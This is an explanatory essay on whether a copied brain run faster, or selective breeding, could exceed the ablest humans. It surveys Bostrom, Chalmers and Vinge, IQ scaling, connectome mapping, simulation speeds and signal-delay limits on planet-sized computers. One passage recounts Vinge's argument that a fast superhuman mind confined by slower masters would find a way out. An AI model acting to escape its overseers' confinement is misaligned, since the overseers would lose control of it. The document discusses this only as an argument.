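# Can human intelligence be scaled up by running a copied brain faster or by selective breeding?

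## The two thought experiments and the limits they are meant to test

A few people in recorded history have reasoned, learned and solved problems far better than everyone else. Much of the case that a mind could go much further than they did rests on thought experiments, and two of them come up often. In one, a computer runs a copy of a genius's brain much faster than the living brain worked, on hardware that may be as large as a planet. In the other, people breed for intelligence over many generations, as farmers breed cattle for milk.

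Both thought experiments are arguments about what is possible, and the second does not recommend breeding people. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) grants that selective breeding could in principle raise human intelligence, notes the political and moral hurdles, and moves on to other methods. People use both thought experiments to argue that the smartest humans so far do not mark the limit of intelligence. Whether that follows depends on the premises, and a good deal on what "limit" means.

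### The copied brain

Whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the recipe: scan the structure of a brain in detail, then build software so faithful to it that it behaves in essentially the same way. The builders need not understand how the brain produces its thoughts. They only have to copy it well enough. With that in hand, the argument runs:

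1. A human brain is a physical system, and its owner's abilities depend on how that system works.
2. A computer can model such a system closely enough to behave as the original would.
3. So a computer could run a copy of the brain of the ablest person so far, and the copy would be as able as that person.
4. The computer could run the copy far faster than neurons work.
5. The computer could also be far larger than a skull, up to the size of a planet, with room for more memory, more simulated neurons or more copies.
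6. A mind as able as the best human, with that much extra time and hardware, would be more intelligent than the best human.

Conclusion: something more intelligent than the best human so far is possible.

Philosophers have paid the most attention to the opening steps. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defends a closely related version of them and lists the people who would disagree. J. R. Lucas argued that humans outdo every machine, based on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thinking. Chalmers replies that Penrose still treats the brain as a mechanism, one that uses quantum processes no algorithm captures, and that engineers could then build an artificial system that uses the same processes.

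John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that a perfect emulation might have no mind at all. *Everything and More*, a philosophy paper on the prospects of emulation, likewise treats the transfer of a person's psychology to the copy as holding "by hypothesis". Chalmers sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That seems reasonable for a question about limits, because a copy that writes down proofs no human could find has exceeded what humans can do, whether or not it has a mind. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical steers the brain and no machine could reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for that view but does not consider the matter settled. Linssen and Koene (2025) see no fundamental reason why a simulation of an individual brain could not behave indistinguishably from the original.

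*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a technical roadmap, but six years later Bostrom wrote that nobody had yet emulated any brain, even that of a roundworm with 302 neurons whose wiring biologists had mapped by the mid-1980s. A wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. These gaps don't show that emulation is impossible, but they do bear on step 3, because Bostrom also allows for cruder emulations, including a "generic" one that resembles an infant and can learn most of what a normal human can. A generic emulation of John von Neumann, the mathematician often cited as an example of extreme ability, would be a baby with no guarantee of growing up to be von Neumann. The argument needs a high-fidelity emulation that keeps the adult's skills.

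Even a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Any intelligence above that of the best human has to come from steps 4 to 6, and I would expect a careful opponent to attack step 6. Chalmers himself treats speed and intelligence as independent, so making a mind faster without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent. He adds that emulation is not obviously an "extendible" method, because past a certain point a better emulation is just a more faithful one.

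### The breeding programme

In the second argument, breeders need a measure of intelligence to select on, usually IQ, a test score that ranks people against a population. The mean score is 100, and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely a trait is spread, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, within one SD of the mean.

1. People differ in intelligence, and part of the difference comes from gene variants whose effects simply add up.
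2. Nobody carries all the variants that raise intelligence.
3. If the most intelligent people in each generation have most of the children, those variants become more common and the average rises.
4. The rise can go on for many generations before it stops.
5. Before it stops, some people, and perhaps the average person, will have passed every human so far.

Conclusion: a living human brain more intelligent than any so far is possible.

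Geneticists call the part of the spread described in step 1 the additive genetic variance. Heritability, used here only in the narrow sense and written *h²*, is that variance as a share of all the variation in the trait. The selection limit is the point at which further selective breeding no longer changes the trait. Steps 1 to 3 are ordinary animal breeding, and steps 4 and 5 amount to a claim that the selection limit lies beyond the human record.

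The selective breeding argument avoids most of the philosophical questions. The resulting brain consists of living cells, so Searle's worry does not arise, and nobody has to build anything. Chalmers remarks that reproduction, like emulation, is not obviously extendible, since improving the reproductive act does not produce more intelligent children. Selective breeding would instead raise intelligence through the choice of parents. Fifty rounds of selection would take 1,000 to 1,500 years, assuming generations of twenty to thirty years, the range Bostrom uses. That is too slow for a policy, but it does not weaken an argument about what is possible.

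### Where the arguments come from

The thought experiment about a fast mind predates the current literature on superintelligence, and its main objection appeared alongside it. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, three based on computer hardware and one on biology. He introduced the sped-up mind while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He suggested imagining yourself locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Given years of your own time, he argued, you would surely find a way out.

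The million is a speed-up factor, the number of seconds of thinking a mind does in one second of outside time. Subjective time is outside time multiplied by this factor, so one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge called such a mind only "weakly" superhuman. He thought strong superhumanity would take more than speed, and doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever arrive at human insight, an example later writers often borrowed.

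Five years later, Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, turned Vinge's contrast into two definitions for transhumanists, people who want to extend human abilities through technology. Weak superintelligence is a human-like brain run at a faster clock speed, perhaps an uploaded human at a thousand times the normal rate. Strong superintelligence is also better in quality. Bostrom wrote only that "some people think" no human brain could match the strong form at any speed, and he cautioned that the distinction may not be clear-cut.

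By 2014 he distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for a reading group on the book, illustrates the three forms with a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

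A copied brain run faster is a candidate for speed superintelligence, and a planet full of copies is a candidate for collective superintelligence, though Bostrom's usage has shifted. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, another of his papers from 1998, he did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because they are not intellects, since nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Under that older definition, a planet of cooperating copies might not qualify either. Breeding aims at quality superintelligence, and Bostrom expects only relatively weak forms of superintelligence from any biological method.

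Both thought experiments appear briefly in a blog comment from September 2013. The economist Bryan Caplan had posted on Econlib (2013) about a debate between his colleague Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Caplan's default position was "I'll believe it when I see it," and he gave two reasons for doubt. First, he argued that high-IQ adults don't get smarter with time, even if they devote their lives to studying intelligence, so observation offers no sign that intelligent creatures tend to make themselves more intelligent. Second, he argued that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so the gains would shrink over time.

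A commenter signing as "Carl" answered that clever people lack the tools to re-engineer themselves, whereas programmers rewrite software all the time. He added that human technologies, such as nuclear weapons and fibre optics, have often far surpassed their nearest biological rivals before levelling off. He also gave reasons to think the limits lie above the human range. Intelligence varies with brain size, so a brain with ten times as many neurons would be far beyond anything observed. No one has all the gene variants that raise intelligence, and someone who did would be well past the smartest person on record. A digital mind could also think orders of magnitude faster and copy itself.

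I think Caplan and Carl were partly arguing about different things. Caplan's reasons concern the process of creatures raising their own intelligence, while Carl's main points concern whether higher levels are possible. A higher level could be possible even if no creature ever reached it by its own efforts. Carl's point about neurons is weaker than his point about gene variants. It depends on extrapolating from people whose brains differ modestly to a brain ten times the size, which would have problems of cooling and signal delay that no human brain has. The point about gene variants requires less extrapolation, since every variant in question already exists in somebody.

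Another commenter, Eelco Hoogendoorn, supported Caplan with an argument from physics. He wrote that the brain already works at the level of single molecules and is far more energy-efficient than silicon, so any attempt to surpass it would soon run into physical limits. He did not rule out superhuman intelligence, but he expected it to come from a genetically engineered, supersized brain in a vat.

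### Four things a ceiling could be

Hoogendoorn could hold both views because "the ceiling on intelligence" has several meanings, and people can easily switch between them without noticing.

The limit of human intelligence can mean the highest ability any human has shown so far. This is a record, like the greatest weight anyone has lifted. If von Neumann holds it, the limit is his level of ability, and one abler person would raise it.

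The limit of human intelligence can mean the biological limit, the most that a living human brain could reach. Neurons might set this limit. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports research suggesting that adding neurons, or speeding up the signals between them, would soon run into physical limits that stem from the noisy chemistry the cells use to communicate.

The physical limit is the most that any thinking system could achieve under the laws of physics, whatever it is made of. No signal travels faster than light, for example, so distant parts of a large enough computer have to wait for signals from each other. In a paper on very large computing systems, Sandberg concludes that faster systems must be smaller to avoid excessive delays.

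Finally, there is a limit in kind, a boundary on what a human type of mind could understand, however fast or well endowed it is. Chimpanzees, for example, do not acquire complex structured language even with intensive training by humans, and the obstacle does not seem to be too little training. A human limit in kind would be a subject that is similarly beyond us.

By definition, the first three come in a fixed order. If intelligence allows comparison on one scale at all, then

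highest observed ability ≤ biological limit ≤ physical limit,

because the best human so far had a living brain, and a living brain is a physical system. The gaps could be of any size. Human geniuses might sit just under the biological limit while the physical limit lies enormously higher. In that world breeding would stall almost at once, and the copied brain would lose nothing. Or the biological limit might be far off, with breeding good for centuries of progress. The limit in kind does not fit neatly into the ordering. There may be no such boundary, and if there is one, an emulation run at a million times normal speed stays on the human side of it, since the thing is by construction a human type of mind.

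Most writers on the subject doubt that humans have reached the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently hit that limit. Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since the first species to cross that threshold did not need to be any cleverer. Bostrom's argument is a good reason to think intelligence can exceed that of the most intelligent humans so far, but it doesn't show by how much.

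### What a lower bound shows

Both thought experiments give a lower bound on the limit they are meant to test. If a system with ability *x* is possible, then the limit is at least *x*, but the result doesn't show how far above *x* it is. Similarly, a sailor who lets down 200 metres of line without touching bottom learns only that the sea there is deeper than 200 metres. The depth could be 201 metres or 8,000.

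Breeding could raise the lower bound on both limits, but emulation could raise it only for the physical limit. If breeding produces a person of ability *y*, above the human record, then the biological limit is at least *y*, and by the ordering above so is the physical limit. If the emulation reaches ability *z*, then the physical limit is at least *z*, but the biological limit could still be anywhere from the human record upwards, because a computer is not a living brain.

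Only some people who use these arguments spell this out. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, If Anyone Builds It's supplement to a book on AI risk, compares neurons with present-day transistors and calls the transistors "a lower bound on one aspect" of what physics permits. AISafety.info, an introductory site, makes a similar case based on size, speed and copying, but adds that the resulting system would not be infinitely intelligent or able to solve every problem.

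Read this way, Caplan's point about levelling off is no longer an objection to either thought experiment. Improvement does end somewhere but, as a commenter called jsalvatier told him, it need not end anywhere near the human level. A sceptic can likewise reply that showing a mind can beat the human record is no evidence that improvement continues for long afterwards. If a breeding programme stalled, it would show only where that population's useful variation ran out, and another population, or a new mutation, might go further. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) separates two related questions about AI: how much more capable than humans a system could become, and how easily it could get there.

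### Why "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning

IQ is the wrong measure for the size of the gap because it reflects how people rank against each other. A test maker ranks a large sample of people by raw score, then assigns IQs so that the results form a bell curve with mean 100 and SD 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means that about one person in 44 does this well, and 160 means about one in 32,000. On this curve, the top-ranked person among eight billion would have an IQ of roughly 195, with nobody left to rank above that.

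One of Caplan's commenters asked what an IQ of 500 would mean. It would be nearly 27 SD above the mean, which is meaningless as a rank. The same problem applies to the physicist Stephen Hsu's estimate that human gene variants could add up to about 100 SD.

Ratios of IQ scores also depend on the choice of scale. An IQ of 140 is twice an IQ of 70, but on an equally legitimate scale with mean 500 and SD 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6. Chalmers notices the same problem in arguments for an intelligence explosion, a runaway in which each generation of machines designs a cleverer one. If such an argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure. Ratios of speed are easier to interpret. *Superintelligence 5* observes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times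 faster, while it is not obvious how anyone would multiply the quality of thinking by ten.

A ranking also does not show how wide the human range is. Small differences between brains might make large differences in what they can do. This weakens an argument that Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, calls superficially plausible, that all of humanity must fit into a very narrow band of possible intelligence because the slowest and the sharpest humans have almost identical brains. IQ cannot show how wide the range is either, because the scale assigns 15 points to one SD of human variation, whatever the size of that variation.

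People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a well-established pattern that psychologists summarise with a general factor, *g*. Many researchers take *g* to be the core of cognitive ability, but Chalmers cites Cosma Shalizi's view that it is a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real among humans, the correlations that define it might not hold in a brain with ten times the neurons, or in the fiftieth generation of a breeding programme.

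Rescaling does not affect the central claim of both thought experiments, because "more able than the best human so far" requires only a ranking, which any sensible change of scale preserves. Chalmers also shows how to avoid the word "intelligence" by arguing instead about a specific capacity that can be compared between systems, such as skill at programming. Whether a speeded-up copy of von Neumann could prove a theorem that has defeated every human mathematician is a definite question even if the copy has no IQ score.

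## How fast a copied brain could run

A sped-up copy of von Neumann has to think both as well as he did and faster, and there is a trade-off between the two. A model that tracks only which neurons fire needs far less computing per second of simulated life than one that tracks every molecule, so the same machine can run it much faster. But it may leave out something that made von Neumann good at mathematics. Nobody yet knows how much detail is enough. Estimates of the speed-up factor range from about five to more than 10,000, partly because people have different kinds of copy in mind.

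### Whether the copy keeps the ability

Chalmers defends the premise by arguing that the body's other organs all appear to be machines, meaning complex systems whose parts obey laws, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He adds that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. If so, a computer could copy a brain by simulating its smallest parts, even if neuroscientists never worked out which larger parts matter.

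This argument strongly supports the claim that a copied brain could have the original's abilities. It doesn't show that the copy could run fast, because simulating a brain particle by particle would be far too slow on any ordinary computer. The thought experiment requires a copy that is both faithful and takes little computation to run.

Penrose's objection that brain function may not be computable also weakens the case for a faster copy. Chalmers replied that engineers could build a device that uses the same quantum processes as the brain. Such a device could match the brain's ability, but there is no reason to expect it to run faster, since the crucial steps would no longer happen in transistors. Dreyfus's objection is less serious. He denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols, but it could still work like a network of simple connected units, which computers routinely run.

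Chalmers asks only that an emulation replicate "approximate patterns of behavior". That is enough for his purpose, a machine about as intelligent as an average person, but not for copying von Neumann. An approximate copy might talk and joke like him but be a mediocre mathematician. In living people, small chemical changes can impair one mental ability while leaving others working. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, act on one family of receptors and impair the formation of new memories in patients who can still talk sensibly. On the other hand, some people keep their speech and reasoning after losing a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery, so the brain tolerates some kinds of damage well.

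If a copied brain is judged by its behaviour, it doesn't have to be conscious, but it does have to behave as the original would in situations the original never met. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses this requirement to distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any method that works, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

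A program trained on von Neumann's collected papers would have the same weakness. The thought experiment depends on how he would handle a problem he never saw, which his papers don't show. So the builders have to copy the mechanism of his brain, even though the thought experiment is only about his behaviour.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether copying a brain neuron by neuron is enough or whether the model must include individual molecules and the shapes they take. The model may also need to include hormones, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical links between neurons, and the diffusion of signalling chemicals. The team considers this a strictly empirical question and proposes to settle it in worms, flies and young fish, where researchers can compare a model with the whole animal.

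### Scanning the wiring

Emulating a brain requires mapping its wiring, learning the rules by which its neurons respond and change, and running the resulting model on a computer.

The mapping destroys the brain. Researchers fix it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of every neuron and connection.

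Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Researchers finished the fruit fly's, which has about 140,000 neurons, nearly forty years after the roundworm's. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Researchers have imaged a similar volume of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain. They had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons identified there.

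Mapping costs have dropped from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

A finished wiring map would also lack much of the brain's chemistry. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little about its receptors and ion channels, which help determine its strength. Expansion microscopy may provide some of this missing information. It swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it preserves labels that mark particular proteins.

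### Learning the rules

Researchers have to record from living brains to find out how neurons respond to their inputs. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues set for a "whole brain". The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the larval zebrafish brain and half of the worm's nervous system. Most used a method that samples 1 to 30 times a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal.

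More recording would not be enough, because many different settings of a model can produce the same activity. Researchers also have to stimulate one neuron and measure the effect on another. In a mouse, let alone a person, they can do this for only a tiny fraction of cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that to remain true for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply that knowledge to wiring maps of larger brains.

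Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model from about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the brainstem of a single zebrafish. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. This is good evidence that wiring can reveal function, but the study tested a function that all the fish share. A copy of von Neumann would need the features that made him unlike other people, and a test that averages over individuals can't show that a model captures them.

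The rules for how a brain changes are harder still. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, but synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and connections form and disappear over days or weeks. The sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue, so researchers can use them only once on each brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe reliable tracking of these structural changes as largely beyond the field. An emulation without such changes might behave normally for a few seconds or minutes, but by the afternoon it couldn't remember a lemma it had proved that morning, so a thousand years of subjective time would be of little use to it.

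### Running the model

The most complete working models are of small animals. In the worm, models that combine nerves, a simulated body and surroundings reproduce some basic behaviours. In the fly, the neuroscientist Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the emulation report, led work on a model that simulates the entire brain with very simple neurons, using the connectome, a map of the brain's wiring. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing cells, the model predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. That is impressive for a model built mostly from a wiring map, but predicting part of a feeding circuit is far less than reproducing one fly's behaviour over its life.

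The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

Larger models exist, but they are based on less biological data. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). It represents each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments whose voltages affect one another. The team used a type of model that concentrates the active electrical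 machinery around the cell body, called "perisomatic" in Neulite's *Publication*, a page from the makers of the simulation software.

The computer took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, according to GeekWire (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told the site that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. He also warned that a model on a supercomputer is not necessarily complete or accurate. The simulated mouse cortex cannot rewire itself, and it lacks neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave.

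Other large brain simulations have also run slower than real time. The 2012 results below come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a human-scale simulation platform.

| Simulation | Neurons | Seconds of computing per second of life |
|---|---|---|
| NEST software on a Blue Gene/P, 2012 | 20 million, simple | under 240 |
| NEST software on the K computer, 2012 | 64 million, simple | under 600 |
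| Human-scale model on 14,012 graphics chips, 2024 | 86 billion, simple | about 120 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million, detailed | up to 32 |

The last two rows are hard to compare because a detailed neuron takes much more computing to simulate than a simple one. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the Fugaku run sustained 7.31 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Thirty-two seconds at that rate comes to about 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second. For mouse neurons with at most five compartments, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million. The extra detail therefore takes at least 6,000 times as much computing, although some of that may be inefficiency.

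At the level of computation used in the Fugaku simulation, a human brain running at life speed would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. That is the peak output of more than 30 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing. An advocate of the thought experiment can't assume that one copy would have both the ability of a detailed simulation and the speed of a simple one.

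### The case for 10,000 times

The best-known large estimate starts from the switching speed of transistors. If Anyone Builds It reaches it in a few steps:

1. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second.
2. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second.
3. A transistor can therefore switch about ten million times in the interval between two spikes.
4. Suppose that reproducing the effect of one spike takes 1,000 switches, each of which has to wait for the one before.
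5. Ten million divided by 1,000 leaves a speed-up factor of 10,000.

The word "wait" matters in step 4 because only the longest chain of dependent steps limits the speed. A brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel, and a machine with enough transistors could do the same. Parallel work makes the machine bigger but adds hardly any time. For example, summing 1,000 inputs to a neuron takes 999 additions, but a circuit that adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, finishes in ten rounds.

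The thousand switches represent a spike travelling along a neuron and changing as it goes. They leave out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. The site says that scientists have no agreed figure for that part, but that it would be surprising if the shortest possible chain ran to well over a thousand switches. The site does not present the estimate as a forecast for a full simulation.

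Even so, the interval between spikes may be too long a unit for this calculation. Simulators commonly advance a detailed neuron in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, because its voltage changes much faster than it fires. At that step size, the ten milliseconds between two spikes take a hundred steps. If each step took 1,000 switches in sequence, the speed-up factor would fall from 10,000 to 100. To keep the factor at 10,000, the machine would have to complete each step in ten ticks of a clock that ticks a billion times per second.

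Ten clock ticks per step are enough for a few additions and multiplications in a row, so a circuit built to simulate a very simple neuron might finish each step in time. A neuron with hundreds of linked compartments would probably need longer. This method can't reach Vinge's factor of a million, which would allow only a tenth of a tick per step.

### The case for five times

A much smaller estimate is based on how many present-day chips a human emulation would need and how quickly they could work together. It assumes simplified neurons with about five compartments each.

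Memory determines how many chips the copy would need. If the software stored each of about 100 trillion synapses in 8 to 32 bytes, the copy would take up 0.8 to 3.2 petabytes. That many bytes per synapse is enough to record where the synapse leads, how strong it is and, at the upper end, how it has recently changed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the copy would need 10,000 to 40,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron, scaled up to 86 billion neurons, gives 16,000 to 32,000. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

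With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons. At the top of the same group's range, simulating one neuron takes 4 million operations per second of life, or 400 for each 100-microsecond step. An H100 can do at most about 134 trillion low-precision operations per second outside its specialised matrix units, so it needs about 13 microseconds to advance its neurons by one step. That is a little under eight times life speed, not counting the time needed to deliver spikes and exchange messages with other chips. Allowing time for both, five times life speed is a reasonable upper figure.

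Five times life speed is an upper estimate only for that set of chips. Spreading the same neurons over twice as many chips would roughly halve the computing time per step, at twice the rent. But the estimate is already optimistic compared with the simulations people have run. The 2024 human-scale model used about 14,000 chips, with neurons simpler than these, and ran about 600 times slower than this estimate.

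### What accounts for the gap

The calculation based on transistors assumes that data is available whenever a circuit needs it. In large brain simulations, getting the data to the circuits is most of the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks at mammalian scale, ahead of processing power. They calculate that a single top-end graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain fast enough, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the chip holds 288 gigabytes.

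In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported using their CerebroSim program to simulate 86 billion very simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. They give figures for throughput and scaling but not for how fast the simulation ran compared with a living brain. The program sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, only about 1 per cent of the peak rate of the 18,432 nodes it used. Delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic but many scattered memory accesses. The messages between processes are also tiny, averaging 357 bytes, while the network works best with messages of several thousand bytes.

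The team saved memory with a method that would not work for a copy of von Neumann's brain. Their simulated synapses are random draws from statistical distributions and never change, so the program can discard them and regenerate them from a formula when a spike arrives. In tests, the team's compression methods together cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. A copy of a particular person would need that person's exact pattern of synapses, which no formula would regenerate, so its builders would have to store the pattern and update it as the copy learned.

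Reading that pattern takes time as well. If the program updated all 100 trillion synapses at every step, it would have to move 8 to 32 exabytes (billion billion bytes) per second to run at life speed. The 20,000 H100s can read about 67 petabytes per second, so they would run at least a hundred times slower than life. A better program would update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Since cortical neurons fire perhaps one to five times a second, this cuts the traffic to between 0.8 and 16 petabytes per second, which makes life speed feasible. But even at 0.8 petabytes per second, the chips could run the model only about 80 times faster than life. Rewriting the arithmetic would not get these chips to 10,000 times life speed with the same model.

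Adding chips lets the system handle more memory traffic, but the delay in sending messages between chips then limits its speed. A message on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop. If chips had to exchange messages after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, the simulation could run at most about 93 times as fast as real time, even if the computing took no time.

Spikes take time to travel through the brain, which raises this limit somewhat. In CerebroSim, messages are due after 75.7 steps on average, although some are due after one. Engineers could put neurons with fast connections on the same chip and send only the slower signals across the network. If every signal between chips had at least a millisecond to arrive, the limit would rise to about 930. Going faster than that would require putting the parts of the machine closer together, and a much larger machine would have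 longer delays.

The rest of the gap comes from using general-purpose rather than purpose-built hardware. An H100 is designed to run many kinds of program, so it fetches each synapse from memory, updates it and writes it back. A machine built for one brain could store each synapse beside the circuit that uses it and wire the circuits together directly. One small version of such hardware is BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University with 512 simple electronic neurons, roughly the scale of a worm's nervous system. Their voltages rise and fall about a thousand times faster than those of living cells. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 168 million of these chips, and linking them would bring back the problem of delays.

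*If Anyone Builds It* points out that a brain copied onto purpose-built hardware couldn't learn if its firing rules were wired permanently into the circuits. Designers would have to make the strength of each synapse adjustable, which is feasible, and eventually let the copy grow new connections, which is harder on a chip whose wires are fixed. The chip could send addressed signals through shared channels, but these are slower than direct wires. The fastest designs therefore suit a brain that has stopped learning, and a copy with a thousand years of work ahead of it would have to run on slower hardware.

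## What hardware the size of a planet would add

A fast copy of a brain has to be compact, because its parts wait for signals from each other. In the thought experiment, though, the copy also has a computer the size of a planet. Builders could use the extra room in three ways, and what the larger computer adds depends on which they choose.

Hardware the size of a planet could run a model of a single brain spread over the whole planet, with only the original's neurons. It could instead be filled with separate, compact copies, or run a model enlarged with neurons the original never had. The first two options contain only copies. The enlarged brain begins as a copy, but if it has ten times as many neurons as the original, nine-tenths of it is new.

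Spreading a single copied brain across a planet-sized computer would gain nothing, because its synapses take up 0.8 to 3.2 petabytes however big the computer is. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) cites an estimate that a molecular memory could hold 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, 3.2 petabytes would fit in a cube less than a fifth of a millimetre across. Nobody can build such a memory, and the copy would also need processors and cooling, but even 20,000 present-day chips fit in one data centre. The rest of the hardware would sit idle or store notes and records, which a compact copy could consult just as well.

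### The delay in crossing a planet

Light takes about 42.5 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter. A person would hardly notice that delay, but it is long for a fast emulation. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, quotes Bostrom as saying that an emulation sped up 10,000 times could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one sped up a million times could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. In subjective time, light would take about 7 minutes to cross the Earth for the first emulation and about 12 hours for the second.

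The same arithmetic gives a maximum size. Suppose a signal has to get from one side of the mind to the other within a time *t*, counted in subjective time. With a speed-up factor *k* and the speed of light *c*, the mind can be at most

width = *c* × *t* / *k*.

The table uses 10 milliseconds for *t*, and then a more generous 100.

| Speed-up factor | Subjective time for light to cross the Earth | Greatest width at 10 ms | Greatest width at 100 ms |
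|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 | 42.5 seconds | 3 km | 30 km |
| 10,000 | 7 minutes | 300 m | 3 km |
| 1,000,000 | 12 hours | 3 m | 30 m |

These widths are upper limits, because they are based on signals that travel in a straight line at the speed of light in a vacuum, with no delays at switches. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower. The widths are also based on a one-way trip, so a mind that needed an answer within the same time could be only half as wide.

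The choice of 10 milliseconds matters more. Sandberg assumes a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a brain about 10 centimetres long, so a signal crosses it in one millisecond. In Nautilus, the astronomer Gregory Laughlin also arrives at about a millisecond. But only the brain's fastest fibres carry signals at that speed. Many of the fibres that join the two halves of the cortex carry them at 5 to 10 metres per second, so a crossing takes roughly 10 to 30 milliseconds. Ten milliseconds is therefore a fair figure for ordinary long-distance signals in a brain. A copy that depended on the fastest fibres would have to be a tenth as wide, or 30 centimetres at a speed-up of a million.

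The 100-millisecond column follows Sandberg, who notes that the human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. He concludes that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) gives a similar range, 10,000 to 100,000 kilometres, by multiplying the speed of light by the time over which a conscious state stays unified. But that paper is about whether a system has one unified experience, and a system without one could still be very capable.

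An Earth-wide copy that had to meet the 10-millisecond standard would run at about a quarter of the speed of a living brain. Under the 100-millisecond standard, it could run a little over twice as fast as a living brain. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's point that digital components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons. Builders can use that advantage to make a mind wider or faster, but widening it slows it down.

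### Sandberg's Jupiter brains

Writers often call planet-sized computers Jupiter brains. In his paper, Sandberg tries to work out what physics allows such a machine to do, given four constraints: how densely parts can be packed, how fast each part can switch, how long signals take, and how the machine gets its energy and loses its heat. Limits on density and switching speed stop a single processor from improving forever, so a very powerful machine needs many processors working in parallel.

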